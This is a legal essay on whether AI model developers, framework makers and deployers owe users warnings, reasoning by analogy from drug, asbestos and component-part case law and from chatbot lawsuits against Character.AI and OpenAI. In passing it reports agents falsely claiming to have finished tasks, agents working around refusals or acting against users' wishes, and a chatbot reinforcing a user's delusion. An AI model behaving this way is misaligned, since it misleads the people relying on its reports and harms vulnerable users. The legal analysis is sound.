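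The court limited its objective test to drugs and medical devices, but its reasoning could help some people harmed by agents. Suppose an agent leaked an employee's private messages, and the company's IT manager would have installed it whatever its documentation said. By analogy with *Himes*, the employee might still win if the manager would have passed on a proper warning and a prudent employee would then have kept personal accounts away from the agent.

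The clinic patient could not use this argument because she had no decision to make. She would still have to prove how the deployer would have acted, a kind of proof the California court did not require of Himes.

### Four candidates for the doctor's place

The drug cases suggest four conditions for treating someone else as a learned intermediary. The intermediary must understand the warning, judge whether and how the product suits the person at risk, and talk to that person. The supplier must also have good reason to expect all this, which was the decisive point in *Reyes* and *MacDonald*.

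| Candidate | Understands the warning | Judges the individual case | Talks to the person at risk | Supplier can reasonably rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's IT department | Usually, in a large firm | Partly, if it sets permissions for each role | Staff, but not outsiders | Often, as regards staff |
| Hospital using a medical agent | Clinicians know the medicine, but perhaps not the software | Yes, if a clinician reviews each decision | Yes | Only with that review |
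| Paid installer | Uncertain | Possibly | Yes, briefly | Rarely |
| Cloud host with one-click set-up | Yes | No | Only through its screens | No |

An IT department can change the product in ways a doctor cannot. A doctor can adjust a dose or stop a drug, but an administrator can block an agent from deleting files or confine it to a sandbox, which fits the Restatement's phrase about being in a position to reduce the risks. The comparison is weaker when it comes to the person at risk. A patient can refuse treatment, but an employee may have no say in whether her employer uses an agent, and the department works for the employer and does not owe her a doctor's duty. A department that gives the same settings to five thousand people resembles the polio clinic more than a doctor treating one patient. If an employee installs an agent without telling the department, the department is not an intermediary.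 Suppliers of business products can also invoke a separate doctrine on informed buyers, which courts developed largely in cases about industrial materials.

The original rule may apply directly in a hospital if the agent is a prescription medical device and a clinician decides what to do with its advice. The clinician need not be a doctor. Case notes published with the Third Circuit's *Hoffman v. Sterling Drug, Inc* (1973) mention a decision that treated registered nurses who gave vaccines as learned intermediaries. The Texas nurse in *Reyes* did not qualify because nobody at her clinic weighed each patient's risks.

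*Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (Duffourc and Gerke, 2024) distinguishes autonomous systems that a provider uses to treat patients from systems that only assist a clinician. The rule fits autonomous systems badly because nobody makes an individual judgment about the patient before the system's decision takes effect. Assistive systems are also a problem when they give no reasons. Duffourc and Gerke point out that users who cannot see how a system reached its recommendation may be unable to recognise its errors. Cornish's doctors could have checked her eyes if Sterling Drug had told them what to look for, but a warning that a model is sometimes wrong does not tell a doctor which patient to check. When a hospital uses an agent only to schedule appointments, no clinician exercises medical judgment, so the hospital is in the same position as any other deployer.

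A paid installer has one advantage as an intermediary, because he sits down with one customer and could ask what she wants the agent to do. But he needs no licence, and he may know less about the software's risks than the Montana pharmacist knew about medicine. He also leaves when the job is done, whereas Cornish needed someone to watch for symptoms over several years. The framework's maintainers usually do not know who he is. They could more reasonably rely on installers if they trained them and required them by contract to explain the settings, which would be one way of following *Davis*. But OpenClaw's licence lets anyone install the software without promising to explain anything.

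A cloud host has the expertise to act as an intermediary, but its one-click service is designed to work without individual attention, so no employee considers whether a retiree should connect an agent to his bank account. The polio cases are the closest parallel. *Reyes* makes it hard for a model developer or a framework's maintainers to plead ignorance, because the press had widely reported one-click installation by March 2026. Tencent's engineers did meet the people who queued for help, but they served so many in one day that the event also resembled a mass clinic. Moonshot and MiniMax offered one-click installation themselves, so they had no intermediary to rely on. The host is better understood as a supplier with its own duty to warn than as a learned intermediary, and it can meet that duty with a warning on the page where the customer clicks.

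A consumer who installs an agent on his own is like someone buying medicine over the counter. He chooses the product, sets its permissions and reads whatever information he is given. No one else evaluates the danger for him, so the supplier must warn him directly. This is easier for a software maker than it was for Wyeth, whose vaccine came in bottles that the recipients never saw. A framework can display a warning when the user first starts it, and again just before it deletes something.

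None of these candidates would have spoken to the clinic patient. The drug rule assumes that the doctor chooses the product for the person at risk, but a deployer can protect a stranger only by restricting what the agent may do.

### Could an AI system be the intermediary?

Lawyers have also asked whether an AI system could replace the doctor in the original rule. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) observes that AI tools already suggest medicines and predict side effects, sometimes more accurately than physicians, and that some let patients avoid seeing a doctor. The law firm thinks the rule's rationale could extend to doctors assisted by AI, and potentially to AI acting alone. It adds that drug makers may have to supply warnings in formats suited to AI if they expect such systems to process their data directly.

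The main obstacle to treating an AI system as a learned intermediary is probably legal responsibility, not knowledge. A good system may also have more time to question a patient than a doctor does. But the rule relieves the drug company of warning the patient directly because a doctor takes over a legal duty to her. An AI system has no licence and cannot be sued. Unless its developer or the clinic that uses it accepts the doctor's responsibilities, the patient could lose her claim against the drug company without gaining a reliable claim against anyone else.

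Developers have so far been reluctant to accept that role. In 2026 Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith, described a new AI feature that reviews users' medical records and gives personalised guidance. Its developer says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". A drug company could hardly rely on the feature for medical judgment when the developer disclaims that purpose.

Lanphear reviews court decisions on whether software counts as a product, a question that comes before the learned intermediary rule, which she does not discuss. She sees courts becoming more willing to treat software as a product. She expects plaintiffs to argue that a disclaimer is inadequate if the tool's design encourages people to rely on it for medical advice. She thinks causation may be the developers' strongest defence, because users often have existing illnesses and other sources of information. That defence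 would be weaker if a drug company had treated the AI system as the patient's only adviser.

A similar question arises when an agent reads a framework's documentation for its user. The framework's maker might argue that the agent could explain the risks better than a long manual. But in the two-week test of OpenClaw agents, some agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. A supplier that relied on an agent to pass on a safety warning would need evidence that the agent does so.

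### For and against extending the rule

The best argument for extending the rule to deployers is that they control the settings. A framework's maintainers can give an administrator twenty pages on permissions and prompt injection that would be useless to most employees. Extending the rule would encourage suppliers to write that detailed warning and place responsibility on the party best able to act on it. Warnings from several sources can also confuse people. Bexis, criticising *Karl*, argued that direct warnings from drug companies would leave patients not knowing whom to believe when their doctors disagreed. An employee who received conflicting instructions from the IT department and a model developer could have the same difficulty.

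Those benefits depend on the intermediary passing on the warning, and even doctors often fail to do so. O'Hern cites a 1997 survey by the US Food and Drug Administration in which only a third of 1,000 patients had heard from their doctors about dangerous side effects. Deployers have no common training or professional code, and no duty like informed consent requires them to tell the people affected about the risks. Many suppliers also sell directly to consumers, whom they can warn as easily as they can warn administrators. If a court extended the rule to every deployer, a model developer could defeat a failure-to-warn claim by sending a technical notice to an installer who had no money to pay damages and no duty to tell his customer anything.

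The principle behind *MacDonald* would work better for agents than a fixed rule. A supplier could rely on a deployer to give warnings when that reliance was reasonable. This would protect a developer that sold an agent to a hospital where clinicians reviewed each recommendation, but not one that expected a cloud host to warn retirees during a one-click installation. The disadvantage is that a supplier might not learn until trial whether a court agreed that its reliance was reasonable. Drug companies have a clearer rule and can plan around it. Suppliers could reduce the uncertainty by requiring business customers to appoint a trained administrator and checking that they had done so.

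## Asbestos and component-part cases: when a supplier must warn about someone else's product

Sterling Drug and Wyeth had made the medicines that hurt people, so they argued mainly about whom they had to warn. A developer whose model runs inside another company's framework can raise the more basic defence that the danger arose in the finished agent, which it neither designed nor sold. American makers of engines, valves and industrial materials have used the same argument for decades.

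### Liability for a part

Section 5 of the 1998 Restatement states the usual rule. A company in the business of selling components is liable for harm from the finished product in only two situations:

- The component itself is defective, and that defect causes the harm.
- The company takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

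The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted this rule in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), after finding that every court to consider it had done so. Davis worked on a line of metal presses at a Sharp microwave oven factory. Komatsu had made the presses, and each had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when anything breaks it. But the line's layout put an unloading robot inside the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. Davis was reaching in for a piece of scrap when a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. Orii, the company that had drawn the layout to Sharp's specifications, settled. The federal trial court dismissed the claims against Komatsu, finding that its presses had been reasonably safe when they left its factory.

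A framework company that switched off a model's safeguards to make its agent run smoothly would be in much the same position as Sharp. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that in such a case the model developer should bear a smaller share of liability and the deployer or user a larger one.

The courts' main reason for the rule is that a component maker would otherwise have to hire experts to check machines it had no part in designing. The Tennessee judges quoted a federal appeals court, which wrote that "mere suppliers cannot be expected to guarantee the safety of other manufacturers' machinery."

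A component maker loses this protection if it designs a part specifically for the finished product, helps to modify that product to accept the part, or plays a substantial role in choosing the part. Building to the buyer's specifications does not remove the protection, and neither does technical advice by itself. A model developer would therefore keep the protection if it only answered a framework company's support questions, but would probably lose it if it trained a model to work with that framework's tools.

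In a case that reached the Fifth Circuit, Fuji had made the engine in another company's generator, which put it in a position similar to a model developer's. The plaintiffs, who sued over several deaths, alleged that the warnings about the generator were inadequate. The trial court held that Fuji owed the dead no duty because it had made only a component.

The harder question for a model developer is whether the model itself is defective. Sharkey warns that developers who disclaim responsibility for products built on their models may still be liable for a defective component. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, a federal court in Florida has let a component-part claim against Google proceed in a chatbot case. Developers will probably cite a comment to section 5 that says a component seller need not warn a sophisticated buyer that the part is unsuited to the buyer's special purpose. For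 example, a model that is safe for drafting letters may be unsafe when it has the password to a clinic's booking system. But this defense is weak if the developer advertises its model for use in agents, because building an agent is then hardly a special purpose.

### Valves, pumps and other companies' asbestos

Section 5 covers parts that go into a larger product. In the asbestos cases, the danger came from parts that someone else put into or around the defendant's product.

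Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of the aircraft carrier USS Oriskany from 1965 to 1967, and the work released asbestos dust. In 2004 he developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, and died just over a year later. His family sued Crane, which had made valves for the ship, and Warren, which had made pumps. The equipment had originally contained asbestos gaskets and packing, but the Navy had replaced them with other companies' parts long before O'Neil came aboard. Other companies had also made the asbestos insulation outside the equipment.

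In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the manufacturers of valves and pumps. The Navy's specifications had called for asbestos, and there was no evidence that the equipment needed it to work. The court reasoned that a manufacturer cannot control other companies' products, earns nothing from them and should not have to become an expert in them. It also feared that users would receive too many warnings, and said a broader duty could require match manufacturers to warn about dynamite. The court rejected the family's negligence claim as well, holding that foreseeable harm does not by itself create a duty.

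The court recognised two exceptions, each of which it drew from an earlier California case:

- **The defendant's own product contributes substantially to the harm.** A worker became ill from the dust of metals and abrasive discs that he used with power tools. According to his complaint, the tools had no function without the discs, and the discs were harmless without the power of the tools.
- **The defendant takes a substantial part in creating the harmful combination.** A company designed a shaker bin for a particular spot in a factory, beneath an exposed rotating shaft. Its designer had visited the site but never noticed the shaft, which later caught a worker's arm as she cleaned the bin.

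The court thought the case against a manufacturer might be stronger if its product could not operate without a defective part, but it left that question open.

### Products that need a dangerous part

Seven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court considered equipment of that kind in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries had served on Navy ships whose pumps, blowers and turbines required asbestos to work as intended. The manufacturers delivered much of this equipment as "bare metal", without asbestos, and the Navy added it later. Both men developed cancer and died while their cases were under way. The companies that made the asbestos had gone bankrupt and the Navy was apparently immune from suit, which left the equipment makers as defendants.

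Lower courts had taken three approaches. Some held a manufacturer liable if it could foresee the dangerous addition, while others excused any manufacturer that had not supplied or installed the dangerous part itself. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six of the nine justices, chose the approach between them. The manufacturer has a duty to warn if three conditions hold:

1. Its product requires another part.
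2. It knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous when people use it as intended.
3. It has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

A product "requires" a part if the manufacturer tells customers to add it, if the manufacturer installs such a part knowing it will have to be replaced with a similar one, or if the product would be useless without it. The majority reasoned that the maker of the main product usually understands the combination better than the maker of a part, who may know only that the part could be used in many different products. It left open whether a parts maker sometimes has a duty to warn too.

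The Court sent the cases back for the trial court to apply the new test, without holding the manufacturers liable. It confined the test to maritime law, which has traditionally shown special concern for sailors, and declined to define the rule for other cases. The law firm Faegre Drinker points out in *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* that section 5 generally limits a supplier's warnings to the risks of its own product. Still, a person injured on land would have some support, because the Court cited decisions from New York and Maryland that had taken the same approach.

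Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the test would be hard to apply. He asked whether a product requires a part that merely works better than the alternatives, and why the whole ship should not count as one integrated product. He also doubted that a seller of hot dog buns should have to warn about processed meat. His question about required parts is hard to answer for AI agents, because a framework may run on a weak model but be much more useful with a strong one.

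### Leaving the warning to the buyer

Crane and the companies in *DeVries* had not supplied the asbestos at issue. A company that did supply it must warn, but under the sophisticated intermediary defence it may be able to rely on an informed buyer to pass the warning on.

During the 1970s Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. Johns-Manville's cement pipe contained traces of it. William Webb handled that pipe as a warehouseman and truck driver between 1969 and 1979, without any warning about the dust. He was diagnosed with mesothelioma in 2011. A jury assigned 49 percent of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18 percent to Special Electric and 33 percent to others. The trial judge then ruled that Special Electric was not liable for failing to warn.

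In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), the California Supreme Court upheld an appeals court's decision to overturn that ruling. It adopted the defence but required the supplier to prove that it had adequately warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was aware or should have been aware of the specific danger. The supplier must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would later encounter the product. Whether the reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could effectively have warned those people itself.

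Special Electric could not show any of this conclusively. Johns-Manville had known about the hazards of asbestos since the 1930s, but there was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other forms, and one of Special Electric's brokers had called crocidolite safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A former employee testified that Johns-Manville had not warned even its own workers before the mid-1970s.

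The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a ski binding manufacturer had warned a rental shop that its bindings did not work with certain boots. The manufacturer had no effective way to reach each skier, and the shop had its own duty to warn customers, so the manufacturer could reasonably rely on the shop.

Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed that the jury's verdict should stand but objected to part of the test. She thought a supplier that gives no warning should escape liability only if it knows its buyer is aware of the danger, since warning a direct buyer takes so little effort. She added that information technology may now let suppliers find and warn people further down the supply chain.

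### A model sold through an interface

None of these decisions concerned software, so they apply to agents only by analogy. Suppose the framework in the clinic case belongs to a company that pays a developer for each use of the developer's model.

Under section 5, the court would have to decide whether the cancellation came from the model or from the way the company used it. If the same model overrides other people's bookings in several frameworks, the fault is probably in the model. If it does so in only one, the cause is more likely that framework's instructions and tools. The contract and the correspondence between the companies would show whether the developer helped design the agent.

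*O'Neil* might help the developer less than it helped Crane. The model's output specified the cancellation and the framework carried it out, so the model and framework resemble the power tool and the abrasive disc. The developer's advertising would matter a great deal, because a company that promotes a model for operating websites intends the activity that caused the harm.

*DeVries* does not fit the developer well, because a model can answer questions without any framework. Sharkey still applies the decision to developers. She compares an image generator to the bare-metal turbine and suggests that its maker may have to warn or build safeguards once it learns that others are training the generator on abusive images. But the generator does not need those images to work, so her reading comes close to the foreseeability rule the Court rejected. A developer that actually knows of the misuse might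 still be negligent.

The sophisticated intermediary defence would depend on what the developer told the framework company and knew about it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use the models, while deployers are often smaller and less technically capable. A warning that models can make mistakes would probably be too general, just as Johns-Manville's general knowledge of asbestos was not enough. The developer would need to describe the specific problem, such as a tendency to work around refusals. It could also require the framework company to show users that warning. If the developer learned that the company had hidden the warning, it could no longer reasonably rely on the company.

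### A model anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, may never learn who uses it. That makes substantial participation hard to prove, unless the developer helped a particular framework company adapt the model. The developer would still be responsible under section 5 for a defect already in the model at release.

The developer of a downloadable model might compare it to a raw material. In *Webb*, the California Supreme Court described an earlier case in which a supplier of silicone compounds for breast implants had no duty to warn patients. The material was not inherently dangerous, the buyer was sophisticated, manufacturing changed the material substantially, and the supplier had only a limited role in the finished product. A large software company that retrains a downloaded model might meet the conditions of a sophisticated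 buyer and substantial change, but a retiree who runs the model unaltered meets neither. The comparison is also imperfect because, according to the Restatement, a basic raw material such as sand cannot have a defective design, whereas developers make many design choices in training a model.

A supplier cannot easily rely on an intermediary it does not know. The developer can publish warnings with the download but would struggle to prove that it reasonably expected unknown people to pass them on. A court would consider what the developer knew about its users and whether it had promoted the model to consumers or only to specialists.

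The injured person must prove which model was involved. According to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, this is often harder with a downloaded model than with one used through an interface, which can log its use. He discusses a cyberattack, whose perpetrator has good reason to hide the tool, whereas in an ordinary agent accident the deployer's records may show which model was used. Ramakrishnan observes that the difficulty of proof gives developers an incentive to release models for download, the riskier option, but that under a negligence rule they must weigh this incentive against the greater chance that a court will find the choice careless.

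### A framework that accepts any model and any add-on

A framework resembles the bare-metal equipment in *DeVries* more closely than a model does. OpenClaw cannot plan anything without a language model, so it would meet the Court's first condition. Its maintainers state in their documentation that prompt injection is unsolved, which would help prove they knew of a danger. Whether OpenClaw met the condition about users would depend on who installed it. Maintainers might reasonably expect the programmers using it in February 2026 to recognise the danger, but they could much less easily expect this of the crowd that queued at Tencent in March.

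A framework's makers could reasonably object that they cannot study every model their software accepts. One asbestos court noted that the Navy approved more than sixty types of packing. The makers could still warn about failings common to language models, and add a specific warning for any model they recommend or select by default.

Add-on skills are different because the framework runs without them. If a user finds and installs a malicious skill on her own, *O'Neil* and *DeVries* both favour the framework's makers, even if they could foresee that she would install it. Their position would be weaker if they ran the marketplace, recommended the skill or let the agent install skills without asking the user.

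Agents can also choose components. Srinivasan (2026) describes an agent that hands a task to another company's agent, which calls a third, so that no person chose the combination. She points out that the component-part rule assumes static components. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes a related difficulty: software such as OpenClaw, which runs on a schedule and keeps its memory between sessions, produces long and partly opaque chains of causes. The company that wrote the rules for selecting components might then be the best candidate for a duty to warn, because it decided how much choice the agent would have.

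*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) proposes that courts weigh factors including each party's expertise and participation, the specific uses it should have foreseen, and the point at which a safety measure would have been most efficient. This approach suits a changing combination better than section 5 does, but it is open to Justice Gorsuch's complaint that companies cannot tell in advance what they must do.

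The framework's makers could hardly rely on a cloud host to warn users because, unlike the ski-binding company, they can reach each user directly.

### Volunteers and free software

OpenClaw is free, and a volunteer maintainer might not count as a seller. Section 5 covers those "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing" components, as The Florida Bar quotes it, and the Restatement's general rule on defective products has the same limit. The word "distributing" suggests that the rule could cover a company that gives software away to attract customers. A programmer who publishes a tool in her spare time is probably not in any business. The European Union's new directive expressly exempts free software outside commercial activity, whereas an American court would have to interpret the Restatement's phrase.

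Many projects fall between the company and the hobbyist. In *What you ship might sue you*, a talk to software developers, the lawyer Pusey (2025) suggested that courts could treat a project as commercially distributed if a company funds or employs its maintainers. The OpenClaw Foundation sells nothing, but it has paid developers and corporate donors. A court would probably want to know who pays for the work, what the donors gain from it and who approves each release.

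Negligence might apply even if product liability does not. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the limits on product liability, but stresses that negligence law imposes a general duty of care that does not depend on a sale. A maintainer who knowingly published dangerous default settings could therefore be sued for a resulting injury, although the injured person would have to prove carelessness.

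In practice, open-source software has long escaped tort liability. According to Lawfare, the majority view is that its developers should bear no legal responsibility, and that any liability should fall mainly on companies that ship products containing code with known flaws. Choi (2025) disagrees in *Tainted Source Code*. He argues that it is impractical to make commercial vendors inspect every open-source package they use, and that courts should treat donated code as they treat tainted donations of food and blood. His *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* adds that the supposed immunity of open-source AI depends on a discredited idea that charities need not pay for the harm they do.

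Choi argues persuasively that generosity does not excuse carelessness, but he acknowledges that contributors are often anonymous and scattered, which makes the law hard to enforce against them. Few could pay damages, and the threat of lawsuits might drive away the people who fix security flaws. The argument for liability is much stronger against a funded organisation with paid staff that signs each release.

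Maintainers usually rely on their licence. OpenClaw's MIT licence gives no warranty and excludes liability "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise." McQuaid cites such licences in *Open Source Maintainers Owe You Nothing* to support the view in his title. The clinic patient never accepted the licence, so it should not defeat her claim, whatever its effect on people who did. A person who installed the software with one click might also argue that she never saw the licence.

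A warning in the documentation gives the maintainers a better defence than the licence, at least against users who could be expected to read the warning. It also informs cloud hosts of the danger, so they have less excuse for not warning their own customers. But it is also evidence that the maintainers knew of the danger, and it covers only the risks it describes. OpenClaw states that no setup is perfectly secure, but a user would not learn from this that the agent might lose an instruction, as Summer Yue's apparently did. The statement would also not defeat a claim that the design itself was unsafe, just as Goodrich's tire label did not. Pusey also warned that maintainers who advertise software as safe may create an express warranty, a promise on which a user could sue.

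## The chatbot cases in American courts: Garcia v. Character Technologies and the suits against OpenAI

American courts have begun to consider failure-to-warn claims against AI companies in suits over chatbots, which answer a user's messages but usually don't act on the user's accounts or files. The plaintiffs allege that a chatbot contributed to a suicide, a delusion or a shooting. Most of the cases are still at an early stage.

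### The death of Sewell Setzer

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a model that could hold open-ended conversations. Google declined to release it to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two left that November and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people chat with characters that imitate celebrities, fictional people and professionals. The app was rated for ages twelve and over until August 2024.

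Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was fourteen. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones* and came to believe he was in love with one of them. He grew withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they confiscated his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few last messages with the character and died by suicide.

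His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. This account of events is hers. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before anyone had produced evidence, and at that stage the judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all but one claim go forward.

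Judge Conway found that Garcia's allegations, if true, could plausibly entitle her to compensation. As The Dispatch explained, a ruling of this kind does not decide the merits. Garcia had not yet proved that the app was defective, that it caused her son's death or that a warning would have prevented it. Lawyers in later cases can cite the order, but a trial judge's order does not bind other courts.

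### Is a chatbot a product?

Florida applies strict liability only to products. Its courts follow the 1965 Restatement, which gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair but does not define "product". The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product.

The defendants had some support for arguing that a chatbot is not a product, because courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected a product claim that video games, films and internet material had led a young man to kill. Courts disagree about social media. In 2023 one California judge decided that Facebook was more like a service, while another let product claims proceed over how several platforms function. A Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product in 2022, in a suit claiming that the app had distracted a Lyft driver who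 hit the plaintiff.

Judge Conway took the same approach as the Lyft court and held that Character.AI is a product where Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. She also objected to what the characters wrote about sex and suicide. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

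A jury would have found this distinction hard to apply, because a character's stutter is a design choice but reaches the user as words. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending their analysis of social media to AI systems. That is a lot to conclude from one preliminary order. The law professor Eric Goldman was more sceptical, suggesting in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope".

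### The warning claim and the duty behind it

The defendants argued that the warning claim failed on causation because Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son's use of technology, used parental controls or routinely read software warnings. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who did not read a product's warning label, or who already knew the danger, cannot win a failure-to-warn claim. But Judge Conway knew of no authority that requires a plaintiff to allege a history of heeding warnings. She found it enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept Sewell off the app and sought more help if she had known of its dangers.

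Garcia, the user's mother, was therefore the person who would have acted on the warning. Her allegation is believable because she and Sewell's father took him to a therapist and confiscated his phone. A warning might also have led the therapist to ask about chatbots. At trial, however, Garcia would have had to show that a warning would have reached her, since Sewell had downloaded the app himself.

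The companies also argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care. In Florida, a person ordinarily has a duty to prevent someone's suicide only after taking custody of them, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that nobody had taken custody of Sewell. Judge Conway relied on a broader rule, under which anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the risks when they released the app.

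### Free speech

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Judge Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as the U.S. Supreme Court had let a beer seller assert the rights of its customers. But the company also had to show that a language model's output is speech. The First Amendment protects video games, and the company compared its characters to the ones in those games. Judge Conway found that it had not explained how the two were alike.

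Judge Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Barrett about content moderation. Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it leaves a language model to decide which posts are hateful. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the characters' output was speech. She did not rule out that it could be, so the company could have raised the defence again.

### Google as supplier

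Garcia sued Google under the component-part rule. She alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google, and that Google contributed technology and supplied the computing power without which the app would not exist. Judge Conway found these allegations sufficient. She added that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. A model developer might cite this when another company copies its published research, but it would help much less if the developer had published the model itself.

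Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Google allegedly had that knowledge from its research into LaMDA's dangers. To decide whether the help was substantial, the judge compared Google with Twitter, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 was not liable for a terrorist group's use of its platform. Twitter offered the group the same service as everyone else, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. A cloud host that offers one-click installation to the public is closer to Twitter on this point.

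Google denied any such role. According to Futurism, its spokesperson said that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed any part of the app.

Garcia's claims for negligence, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment also survived. The deception claim rested partly on characters that insisted they were real people. The judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia alleged no offensive physical contact and the conduct was directed at her son when she was not present. Character.AI later settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no jury will decide whether the app was defective or whether Garcia should have received a warning.

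### How a warning claim reads: *Lines v. OpenAI*

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco around the start of July 2026. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* summarises the suit, and the full complaint is available as Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*. The allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

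Lines learned in 2024 that he had bipolar disorder. He had used ChatGPT for recipes and career advice, but in early 2025, during a manic episode, he came to believe that he was Jesus Christ. When he worried that this was a delusion, the chatbot, then running GPT-4o, replied that "doubt is part of the journey." Over the following weeks it began to write in the voice of Jesus. At the end of March Lines attempted suicide and spent almost two weeks in hospital.

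His lawyers plead the missing warning twice, once under strict liability and once as negligence. Both versions have the same three parts.

- **The risk OpenAI knew about.** Lines alleges that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing to a week, after spending more than six months on GPT-4, and overruled its own safety team. He also relies on the company's published figures. In October 2025 it disclosed that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. His lawyers turn this into 800,000 people a week, although 0.07% of the 800 million users they cite is 560,000.
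- **The warning it did not give.** Lines lists psychological dependency, harmful content, the limits of the safety features and the special danger to vulnerable people. He argues that these risks were not obvious, because OpenAI advertised built-in safeguards and ChatGPT imitated human empathy.
- **The harm that followed.** With a warning, he says, he would have used ChatGPT less, and his family and friends could have discouraged him or kept an eye on his use.

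The first part has a timing problem because California law considers what was known or knowable at the time of supply, and much of the evidence dates from after March 2025. Lines does, however, cite OpenAI research, published about a week before his suicide attempt, that linked emotional use of ChatGPT with loneliness. That research helps to prove knowledge of dependency but is weaker evidence about psychosis.

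Causation may be even harder to prove. On 22 March Lines told the chatbot that its messages were "GPT manipulation", but further messages drew him back in. He had already concluded what a warning would have told him, and it did not protect him. A warning in 2024 might have worked better, because he was well then and was reading clinical literature about his condition.

Lines's design claim seems stronger. He alleges that OpenAI could already stop conversations automatically and did so for requests that might infringe copyright. In October 2025, after an update, he asked to speak with God, and the chatbot declined to impersonate a divine being. Lines cites this to show that a safer design was possible all along, much as Martinez pointed to the stronger bead in his suit over the exploding tire.

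His lawyers also cite AB 316, the California statute that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The statute took effect nine months after he was hurt, so OpenAI may dispute that it applies.

### The states' suits

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global* (2026), its attorney general accuses the company of deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Part of the case is in substance a failure-to-warn claim. OpenAI's advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a farm, fix cars and set prices for a tamale business, but according to the state they did not disclose that it makes mistakes. The state also cites OpenAI's promotion of its ChatGPT agent as able to book trips and dinner parties.

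A state that sues over misleading advertising generally does not have to prove what a particular injured person would have done with a better warning, which is the element that gives Lines the most trouble. But the penalties go to the state, so people like Lines still need their own lawsuits.

In September, a judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI from federal court back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling did not decide the merits.

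Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which the same lawyers helped prepare. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe, especially for children, when it had reason to know otherwise. They also object to agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. California sued in November over the attack by OpenAI's agents on the platform Hugging Face.

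Tech Justice Law, the organisation behind Lines's case, and its partners filed four more private suits in San Francisco on the day the eight states sued. A dozen earlier ones were already under way, and California's courts are handling many of these suits together. Florida and the eight other states are each in a separate court, so OpenAI could face conflicting rulings on similar facts.

### Section 230

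Internet companies often rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on a social network, the neighbour can sue the user but usually not the network. The protection does not cover content that the company itself helped to create.

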